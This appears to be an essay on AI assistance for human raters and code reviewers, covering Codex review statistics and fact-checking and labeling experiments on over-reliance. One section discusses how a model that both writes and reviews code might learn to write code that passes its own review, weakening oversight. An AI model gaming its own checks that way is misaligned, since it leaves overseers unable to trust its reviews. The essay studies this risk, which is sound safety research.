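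When an AI critic raises a false alarm or misses a real flaw, it can do more than waste a rater's time, because the resulting mistaken rating becomes training data. An RLHF team would therefore have to estimate the harm from these errors itself, and could not simply copy the settings of a product that developers like.

### What authors' reactions measure

In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz said that multiple times she had thought a Codex comment on her own code was wrong, then found after about an hour of digging that it was right. She also said that OpenAI had hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate review comments, and that even they found it hard to judge comments on code they had not written and did not maintain. Raters are usually also judging code that they did not write and do not maintain.

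OpenAI therefore relies on data from real use. As of October 2025, Codex handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day outside the company and reviewed every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and that over 80% of reactions to the comments are positive.

These are good results for a product that depends on people's willingness to use it. But an author may change the code because the comment is right, because the change is quick and harmless, or because they trust Codex and don't check. Codex often helps to write the change too, which makes it easier to agree. The published figure is therefore consistent with very different levels of accuracy. If 80% of comments were right, and authors acted on 65% of those and none of the wrong ones, they would act on 52% of all comments. If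 only half were right, and authors acted on 70% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones, they would act on 52.5%.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues had 385 participants review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes incorrect. Participants who saw more complex code accepted significantly more of the incorrect revisions. Labeling a revision as written by AI or by a person had no statistically supported effect. On this evidence, the rate at which code authors act on comments is least informative for complex code, where a critic's help would be most valuable.

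The opposite error could also happen. If Trębacz had dismissed the comments after her first reading, the figures would have counted correct criticism as unhelpful.

Comparisons between tools have the same problem, and the tools also count different things. According to *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), 40% of comments from Google's AutoCommenter were resolved, and over 80% of feedback was positive. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a company using a tool based on the open-source Qodo PR Agent and found that 73.8% of automated comments were labeled "resolved", though pull requests took longer to close. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counted a code suggestion as adopted only if it ended up in the project, and found that developers adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The adopted AI suggestions were associated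 with larger increases in code size and complexity. These figures don't show that the Qodo-based tool is more often right than Codex.

A better measure would be whether the accepted code had fewer bugs. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer accepted pull requests that later needed bug fixes. This is encouraging, but they give no figures and describe no comparison group, so other changes at OpenAI during the same period could explain the drop.

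### The same model as writer and reviewer

OpenAI trains its coding models with a different checker from the Codex reviewer that developers use. A training checker can tolerate more false alarms, and it can use extra information about the task to enforce instructions exactly. A deployed reviewer has to work from incomplete descriptions of what the author wanted, so it should not be too sure of the author's intent.

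Trębacz and colleagues think a single checker might fail at both jobs. A coding model trained hard to pass its checks might learn habits that make its code worse for people to review, such as excessive caution or a stylized manner. The separation applies to how OpenAI trains and uses the reviewer, but the deployed reviewer and writer are still the same underlying model given different tasks.

This arrangement is attractive because showing that code is wrong often takes less work than writing it. OpenAI tested Codex on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, varying how much it could think before commenting. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, Codex found a large share of the severe problems. Extra thinking mostly reduced false alarms. The test could not count problems that nobody had found before.

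When the same model writes and reviews code, it may make the same mistakes in both roles or learn to write code that gets past its own review. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, accepts that a model family may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. It proposes adding models that specialize in security.

OpenAI watches for this danger by comparing Codex's reviews of AI-written and human-written code. Codex comments on 36% of the pull requests that its cloud version wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and conclude that oversight is not being meaningfully weakened, though they acknowledge that the two groups of code differ.

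The comparison can't reveal the shared mistakes that matter most, because if Codex writes a bug and then fails to notice it, there is no comment and the bug affects neither percentage. The experiment on thinking time gives more direct and less reassuring evidence. Codex found more of the known problems in human-written code than in its own, and its performance on its own code fell faster as OpenAI reduced the thinking time.

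### Where people look after reading an AI review

Even an accurate review can affect which parts of the code a person examines. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* with 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. The developers reviewed small programs, such as a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game, into which the researchers had inserted 48 problems, ranging from misleading documentation and duplicated code to logic bugs.

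The researchers compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. Developers worked alone in the first, started from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4) in the second, and started from a review that covered every inserted problem in the third. The researchers wrote this last review themselves, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers it was automatic.

| Starting point | Issues in the final review (average) | Inserted problems found | Total time (average) |
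|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7.7 | 50% (median) | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 11.8 | 50% (median) | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 9.6 | Usually all | 57 minutes |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported about four more issues than those who worked alone, but found no more of the inserted problems. ChatGPT's reviews already covered 42% of those problems on average, so the developers added very few. They kept an average of 7.1 of ChatGPT's 8.8 issues and contributed only about 4.7 of their own, while developers working alone found 7.7. The raters in Saunders and colleagues' study also adopted the critic's comments and wrote fewer of their own.

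The extra issues were mostly minor. Two experienced developers from outside the study scored the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The inserted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that unaided developers had found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other findings averaged 1.6. The two developers agreed only moderately, so the difference between the last two averages is too small to mean much. One of ChatGPT's comments noted that a method "might benefit from comments", although the code was fairly self-explanatory. Yet ChatGPT missed a bug in a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16.

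The lines that developers commented on suggest how this happened. Reviews covered about the same number of lines in every condition, but developers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to stay near the places it had mentioned. As a group they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. For the number converter in Java, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the others had commented on, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised three such issues. Two people who begin with the same AI review are therefore less likely to catch what the other misses than two who begin without one.

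With the complete review, developers usually reported every inserted problem, but they didn't save time because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. All of the review's comments were true, so this condition didn't test whether developers would reject false ones. Their average confidence in their reviews was similar in all three conditions, at 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5, even though some had been given every inserted problem and others had found half.

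Tufano and colleagues warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect some effects, such as the differences in time, which were not statistically significant. It also used GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt, which is far weaker than today's AI reviewers. If a critic found 90% of the problems, a narrow search would do much less harm, though the person would still be poorly placed to find the other 10%.

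Steering attention can also help reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed, as seeing an existing comment did in an earlier experiment with 85 participants that Tufano and colleagues describe. A critique probably widens the search if it teaches the reader to look for something new, and narrows it if not. Tufano and colleagues advise developers to do their own review before reading the automatic one.

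*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared an AI review shown at the start with an assistant that developers could question when they wanted, at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers mostly preferred the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. That preference doesn't show which version produces better reviews, and in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, an AI review shown at the start narrowed the search.

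Reviewers also spend time checking the help itself. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that Meta built to write fixes in response to reviewers' comments and tested on its engineers in randomized trials. Reviews took longer when the tool showed its fixes to reviewers, who felt responsible for checking them as well as the author's code. Meta withdrew the tool, then collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to, and the slowdown disappeared.

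In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers looked longer at code labeled as AI-generated, even when they said they treated all code alike. Some adjusted their standards to their expectations of AI. Those who trusted it more expected fewer logical errors and paid more attention to code quality, while those who trusted it less focused on checking the logic.

### When there is more code than reviewers can read

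Participants in these experiments had only a few pieces of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

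The company kept up largely by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer continued to write comments on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

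OpenAI recommends using Codex as an additional reviewer, "not a replacement for human reviews". At this company, AI review replaced some human review, although the company used several tools and He and colleagues do not single out Codex. The pattern may be common for AI-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

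The share of the company's pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but these measures miss bugs that nobody has noticed yet and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

An approval without comment is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have seen that the AI raised no issues and moved on. A rater who must judge more answers than they can read is similarly tempted to accept an answer because the AI raised no issues.

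## What happens when the assistant is wrong: fact-checking experiments

When a reviewer approves code because the AI raised no issues, it may take months to learn whether the AI was right. Fact-checking is easier to study because researchers can establish the correct answers in advance, then look at how raters do on the cases the assistant gets wrong. In a detailed experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues found that most forms of help made no significant difference to raters' overall accuracy, because losses when the AI was wrong offset much of the gains when it was right.

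### Checking sentences written by a chatbot

The researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers used the majority verdict as the gold label for scoring everyone else. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater has to check the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae.

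The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained what they implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

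The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. The researchers recruited the raters through the platform Prolific and did not select them for skill at fact-checking.

On 280 of the sentences, however, no more than 62% of the AI's runs agreed. The AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences, while the raters' majority vote was right about 71.3%. The researchers then asked whether an assistant could still help raters on these sentences, where it was less accurate than they were.

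### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues divided a new set of raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without AI help. One saw the AI's search results, one saw the search results with the quotations the AI had selected, and one saw two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts. The other six saw various combinations of the AI's evidence and reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence.

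A sample report about strawberries and vitamin C shows how much these forms differ. The AI quotes one source that gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg and another that gives the content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 grams. It concludes that strawberries are a good source and gives the verdict "Accurate" with 95% confidence. But a third quotation gives the usual content as 5 to 50 mg, and the reasoning doesn't account for this lower range. Raters who see only the quotations have to compare the figures themselves, while those who also see the reasoning can skip that step and miss the discrepancy.

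The table gives raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. The researchers could make this split even for groups that never saw the verdict.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
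| Verdict | Higher | Not significantly lower | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No significant change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower (about 45%) | 69.8% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower | No significant change |
| Two reports with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The group's other two figures imply the 45%. Reasoning without a verdict also helped when the AI was right and did no significant harm when the AI was wrong, but it did not significantly raise overall accuracy.

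Only the search results with selected quotations did that. The AI's choice of quotations seems to have mattered, because raters took longest with the full search results and their accuracy stayed about the same. Even when the verdict was wrong, the quotations below it could be accurate and useful.

Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped raters most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, even though the display warned them in several places that the AI could be mistaken.

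The two opposed reports neither helped nor hurt. They contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect raters may have ignored them. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A single accuracy figure can't show whether raters trust an assistant too much or too little, because assistance can raise overall accuracy while making raters less accurate than they would be alone on the questions the AI gets wrong. Bridgers (2024) explained this problem in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, before the team had results to share.

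Jain and colleagues treat that drop as over-reliance. They measure under-reliance by how often raters still answer wrongly when the AI is right. By these measures, raters who ignore an assistant completely show no over-reliance and a great deal of under-reliance, as the group with opposed reports did.

Even in the best group, raters were wrong about 14% of the sentences that the AI got right. These errors count as under-reliance, but some of the raters may have had good reason for doubt. Rejecting verdicts they can't confirm would also protect them when the AI is wrong.

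### When help pays

Call the AI's hit rate p. When the AI is right, help raises raters' accuracy by some number of percentage points, the gain. When it is wrong, help lowers their accuracy by some number of points, the loss. Then

change in accuracy = p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

Help improves ratings when the hit rate times the gain exceeds the miss rate times the loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters judge 1,000 answers and the AI is right about 800 of them. On those 800, AI help raises the raters' accuracy from 70% to 85%, so they judge 120 more correctly. On the other 200, it lowers their accuracy from 60% to 40%, so they judge 40 more incorrectly, for a net gain of 80 correct judgments. On a harder batch of 1,000 where the AI is right only half the time, the same effects would produce 75 more correct judgments and 100 more incorrect ones. With these effects, help improves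 overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than 20 / (15 + 20), or about 57%, of the time.

In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict gained nearly 15 points on 60.5% of the sentences, which added 8.9 points to their overall result. They lost about 16.5 points on the rest, which reduced it by 6.5. The net gain of about 2.4 points was too small to distinguish from chance.

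The condition also shows what happens if raters follow an assistant without discrimination. Suppose they adopt the AI's verdict in a fixed share of cases, a, whether or not it is right, and otherwise judge as they would alone. Their accuracy alone is h₁ where the AI is right, h₀ where it is wrong and h overall. With only two possible answers, following the AI corrects a × (1 − h₁) of their judgments in the cases it gets right and spoils a × h₀ in the others. The overall change is

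a × [p × (1 − h₁) − (1 − p) × h₀] = a × (p − h)

Blindly trusting the assistant therefore helps only if it is more accurate than the raters. On the 280 sentences it was less accurate, so blind trust would have lowered their accuracy. The raters did somewhat better than that. When they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they made about half as many errors where it was right and lost about a quarter of their correct judgments where it was wrong.

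### Explanations and quotations in other experiments

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier papers, including one by Bansal and colleagues (2021), that found AI explanations make people agree more with the AI whether or not it is right. It also cites Fok and Weld (2024), who argue that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together because they don't help people verify the answer.

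*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared language-model explanations with search-engine results. When the explanations were wrong, the 80 crowdworkers relied on them too much, and the researchers doubted that explanations could reliably replace reading the retrieved passages. Jain and colleagues extended this work to the cases where the AI was least sure.

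An experiment from Australia's national science agency separates the two kinds of help more clearly. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the statements false. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

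| Help | Time per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Statements accepted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups differed greatly in how many errors they caught. If exactly 30% of the statements were false, these figures imply that participants rejected about 74% of the false statements with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and 41% with the explanation. Participants given the explanation also accepted nearly all the true statements. Average confidence was almost identical in the three groups.

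This experiment probably exaggerates the danger of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer it received. It sometimes objected to a false answer anyway. A critic model, whose job is to find errors, would presumably have objected more often.

Explanations did less harm in an experiment where people could easily inspect the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants an AI's verdict on eight claims, half of them wrong, and let them open two evidence documents on the same screen. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. Participants could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

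Participants accepted the wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 35.5% with neither. These differences were not significant. But participants read less when they had an explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups.

Jain and colleagues' raters also had the quotations in front of them, yet the AI's reasoning and verdicts misled them. The two studies may disagree because they made different comparisons. Jain and colleagues compared assisted raters with people working alone, while everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw a verdict, so it tested only whether an explanation adds to the verdict's influence. Warren and colleagues' participants also knew they were deciding whether to use the AI's answer, which may have made them more critical than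 raters working through dozens of sentences.

### Dividing the work between AI and raters

An assisted rater can do better than an unassisted one and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

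Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis with experiments on generative AI, few of which were in the earlier set. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found and analyzed 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers did only small checks of the agents' work.

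Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by giving raters only the cases where they could do better than the AI. If the AI's confidence in a sentence was above 62%, its verdict stood. Otherwise, a majority of raters decided. Raters handled 280 sentences, and the AI handled the other 1,638 and got about 92% of them right.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
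| AI when confident, otherwise a majority of unassisted raters | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise a majority of raters with search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On the 280 sentences, the majority vote of assisted raters was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. The quotations may not explain all of this difference. The researchers had opened this last experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the assisted raters may have had more practice. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

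Two follow-up studies, both led by Jain, found much smaller benefits from dividing the work between AI and raters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on 1,886 questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was about 19 points more accurate than the majority of raters. Using the AI's answers where it was confident and raters' answers for the rest improved accuracy by only 0.4 points over the AI alone, a gain the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

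One reason was that raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Another was that confidence didn't identify those questions well. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so a developer who relied on it there would send raters an almost random selection of cases.

Xu and colleagues also gave raters the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. They call this over-reliance, but it isn't by Jain and colleagues' earlier measure, because raters did no worse than they would have alone.

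Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger test in which assisted raters did worse. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, lies told by AI systems and plans that an AI agent might carry out. Panels of three unassisted raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The panels and Sonnet made different mistakes, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have given 78.0% accuracy.

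The researchers then showed raters Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no confidence score. The panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. The gains raised overall accuracy by about 4.8 points and the losses lowered it by about 5.6, so the assistance fell short of breaking even and total accuracy slipped to 61.7%.

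Offering alternatives did not prevent raters from following a wrong answer. On a lie-detection dataset, the AI offered three answers. When its top answer was wrong and one of the others was correct, only 11% of the raters who chose one of the three chose the correct one. They couldn't see which answer the AI ranked highest, so the wrong one was probably more convincing in itself.

A second method, which used Google's Gemini, split each task into parts and left raters to fill in the ones the AI was unsure about. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

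These averages also count all errors equally. When raters judged AI agents' plans, they correctly identified 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the three suggested answers and 84.9% with the divided tasks. With help, they became more accurate on safe plans. A developer who mainly wants to catch dangerous behavior could therefore be worse off giving raters this help, even if overall accuracy went up.

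Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, so it cannot establish that assistance caused the changes. Weak assistants may also explain part of the harm. On two of the factual datasets, the models that set the AI's score could search the web, but the assistants could not. On one of those two, raters were 26.3 points less accurate with the three suggested answers.

The researchers also tested dividing items between people and AI, using 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and rating method. Even when they picked the best dividing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the combined system averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. Jain and colleagues' 91.3% therefore seems to reflect favorable conditions, in which the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy and raters did relatively well on the items where it was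 unsure.

### Pay and practice

Raters might follow a wrong verdict because checking it takes effort and brings no reward. Jain and colleagues tested this by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it. But the bonus did not raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on its mistakes as much with the bonus as without it.

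Other incentives may work better. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that "dynamic" incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. Static incentives led participants to pursue the reward at the expense of doing the task well.

Practice changed Jain and colleagues' results more than money did. By a later round, the same pool of raters had worked on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Their unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones.

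Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters' accuracy. The full report, which included the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Letting the AI decide the sentences it was confident about still worked. When unassisted raters decided the rest by majority vote, overall accuracy was 90.3%. It was 90.5% when raters saw quotations and 88.9% when they saw the full report.

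This reversal follows from the break-even condition. When raters improve, the assistant has fewer errors to correct and more correct judgments to spoil, so the gain shrinks and the possible loss grows even if the assistant stays the same. Practice may not be the whole explanation, because weaker raters may have dropped out between rounds. In either case, a developer who tested an assistant on one round of raters could not assume it would still help the next.

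## How suggestions shift judgments that have no agreed answer

Raters' fact-checking can be scored against known answers. But RLHF raters also judge whether a reply is tactful, whether advice about a family quarrel is balanced, or how harmful a request is, and these questions may have no correct answer. An assistant can still change the ratings, and it is hard to tell whether raters noticed something they had missed or moved toward the assistant's judgment.

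### Labeling conversations with a model's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment on this problem in which 410 raters produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from small-group conversations held in New York in 2022 about vaccine decisions and community help during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, pressure from family and friends, and not wanting to get the virus. Raters selected the themes that applied to each quote. In an earlier trial, raters' agreement was low to medium, depending on the theme.

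The researchers had GPT-4 suggest themes for every quote, and five raters labeled each quote in each of four conditions:

- no suggestions
- a line below the quote reading "Suggested tags:", followed by GPT-4's themes
- the same line, with a note that the tags came from AI
- GPT-4's themes already highlighted in the form

A theme became the group's label if at least three of the five raters selected it.

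| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five raters selected | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's themes that at least four selected | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five selected | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the group's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labeled "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

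The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions, and the 0.79 and the 19 come from the plain line of tags. The highlighted form, which took the least effort to accept, had the highest rate of unanimous agreement, at 38%. Raters found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew the tags came from AI. The suggestions didn't save time, although assisted raters also had to answer an extra question about how helpful each set of tags was.

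Raters who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the community's concerns better. Their scores on comprehension checks did not change significantly, which is some evidence that they were still reading the quotes. But the checks were easy by design, because the researchers had chosen quotes on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier raters agreed. A rater could pass them and still rely on GPT-4 for everything difficult.

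### Why more agreement is not evidence of better judgment

GPT-4's score in the table is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers calculate it by treating the group's labels as correct and checking GPT-4's labels against them. GPT-4's score is mediocre when unassisted raters are the reference and good when assisted raters are, although its labels are the same in both cases. For one theme, health education and support from community organizations, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. A developer who graded a model against its own labels after people had reviewed them would partly be measuring how readily people accept the model's suggestions.

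The rise in agreement has the same weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rater working alone would select a theme 45% of the time. At least three of five such raters would select it 41% of the time, and all five would do so 2% of the time. Now suppose GPT-4 suggests the theme, and each rater accepts the suggestion without thinking half the time and otherwise judges as before. Each rater now selects the theme 72.5% of the time, at least three of five select it 87% of the time, and all five do so 20% of the time. These figures would be the same whether or not the theme fits the quote. Raters who read the same suggestion are no longer independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about the quote than it would be if they had worked separately.

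Researchers commonly use agreement between raters to check the quality of ratings, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that suggestions will raise such measures almost automatically. Suggestions also reduce the variety of judgments, which is a loss if the disagreement was informative. An analyst using the assisted labels would conclude that basing decisions on data was one of the most common personal motives for vaccination in these conversations, though it is the rarest in the unassisted labels.

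The assisted labels could still be better. Raters who have to keep 20 themes in mind will overlook some, and a suggestion may remind them. Perhaps the unassisted raters missed 15 quotes in which the speaker really was weighing evidence, or perhaps GPT-4 applies that theme to anyone who mentions having read something, and the raters went along with it. Schroeder and colleagues raise the possibility that suggestions teach newcomers a complex task, but leave it to later work.

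*WhoSaidIt* (2026) gives some support to this more favorable reading. People labeled what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, and an expert later reviewed a set of examples chosen for disagreement. For eight of the nine labels, people were right more than 90% of the time when they applied the label, but they had often found only about half of the cases. In several instances the model caught what they had missed, such as an Italian speaker whose remark that a dish doesn't look vegetarian suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The review probably exaggerates how much people miss overall, because it concentrated on disputed examples. The project showed people the model's answers only after they had recorded their own, to avoid the kind of influence that Schroeder and colleagues measured.

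We can't tell from the published scores which reading is right. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama, an open model from Meta, and Llama's score against the raters it assisted also rose to 0.79. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other at only 0.62. That could mean each group of raters was following whichever model it saw, but it is also roughly what one would expect if both models matched a single correct set of labels at 0.79 and made unrelated mistakes (0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.62). Other data would distinguish the two readings better.

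| Test | If suggestions teach raters | If raters defer to suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Replace some suggestions with themes picked at random | Raters reject most of the random themes | Raters accept them almost as often as real suggestions |
| Compare raters helped by GPT-4 with raters helped by Llama on quotes where the models disagree | The two groups choose similar themes | Each group sides with its own model |
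| Compare both kinds of rating with labels from people who know the community | Assisted labels come closer | Assisted labels come no closer, or move away |
| Remove the suggestions and give raters new quotes | Raters keep finding themes they used to miss | Raters go back to judging as they did before |

The second test may need no new raters, because the researchers are releasing their assisted and unassisted labels. The third looks feasible, because the community workers who wrote the list of themes also labeled quotes from the conversations.

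The fourth test is weaker than it looks, because people can also keep making an assistant's errors after they stop using it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether groups of 12 faces were more happy or more sad. They did 150 trials alone, then 300 in which they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer on about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them and on 0.3% of those where it agreed. Working with the biased AI also made people's own judgments more biased. A change that lasts after the assistant is gone therefore has to be compared with an outside standard before it counts as learning.

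### Opinions that form during the rating

Ratings of helpfulness, harm or political balance depend more on the rater's values than theme labels do, which at least refer to something in a quote. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters have no firm opinion on many such questions, although one might expect people to hold more firmly to judgments based on their values.

A rater can lack a settled opinion in two ways. In the first, the rater has no opinion but answers because the task requires it. The political scientist Philip Converse described this in 1964, when he found that some people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. In the second, the rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. These considerations are real, but a different wording or order would have brought up different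 ones. For example, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are identical.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two collections of human ratings for cases where people had no real opinion or formed one only when asked. In one collection, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and some scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers classified 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and attributed 57% to absent opinions and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive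 later.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Three pairs is a small sample, but the typical rater in both collections was inconsistent fairly often, so the inconsistency was not limited to a few careless people.

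In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly be selecting strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model, and they accept that many ordinary ratings, where one answer is plainly better than another, reflect stable preferences.

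Still, if the choice of raters can reverse nearly one verdict in five, many verdicts must be close, and a small influence from an assistant could reverse them too. If each of five raters has a 45% chance of calling a prompt harmful, the majority will call it harmful 41% of the time. If a critique raises each rater's chance to 55%, that figure rises to 59%. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test AI assistance, but their account suggests it would be effective because raters who form an opinion from whatever is in front of them will form it partly from the critique.

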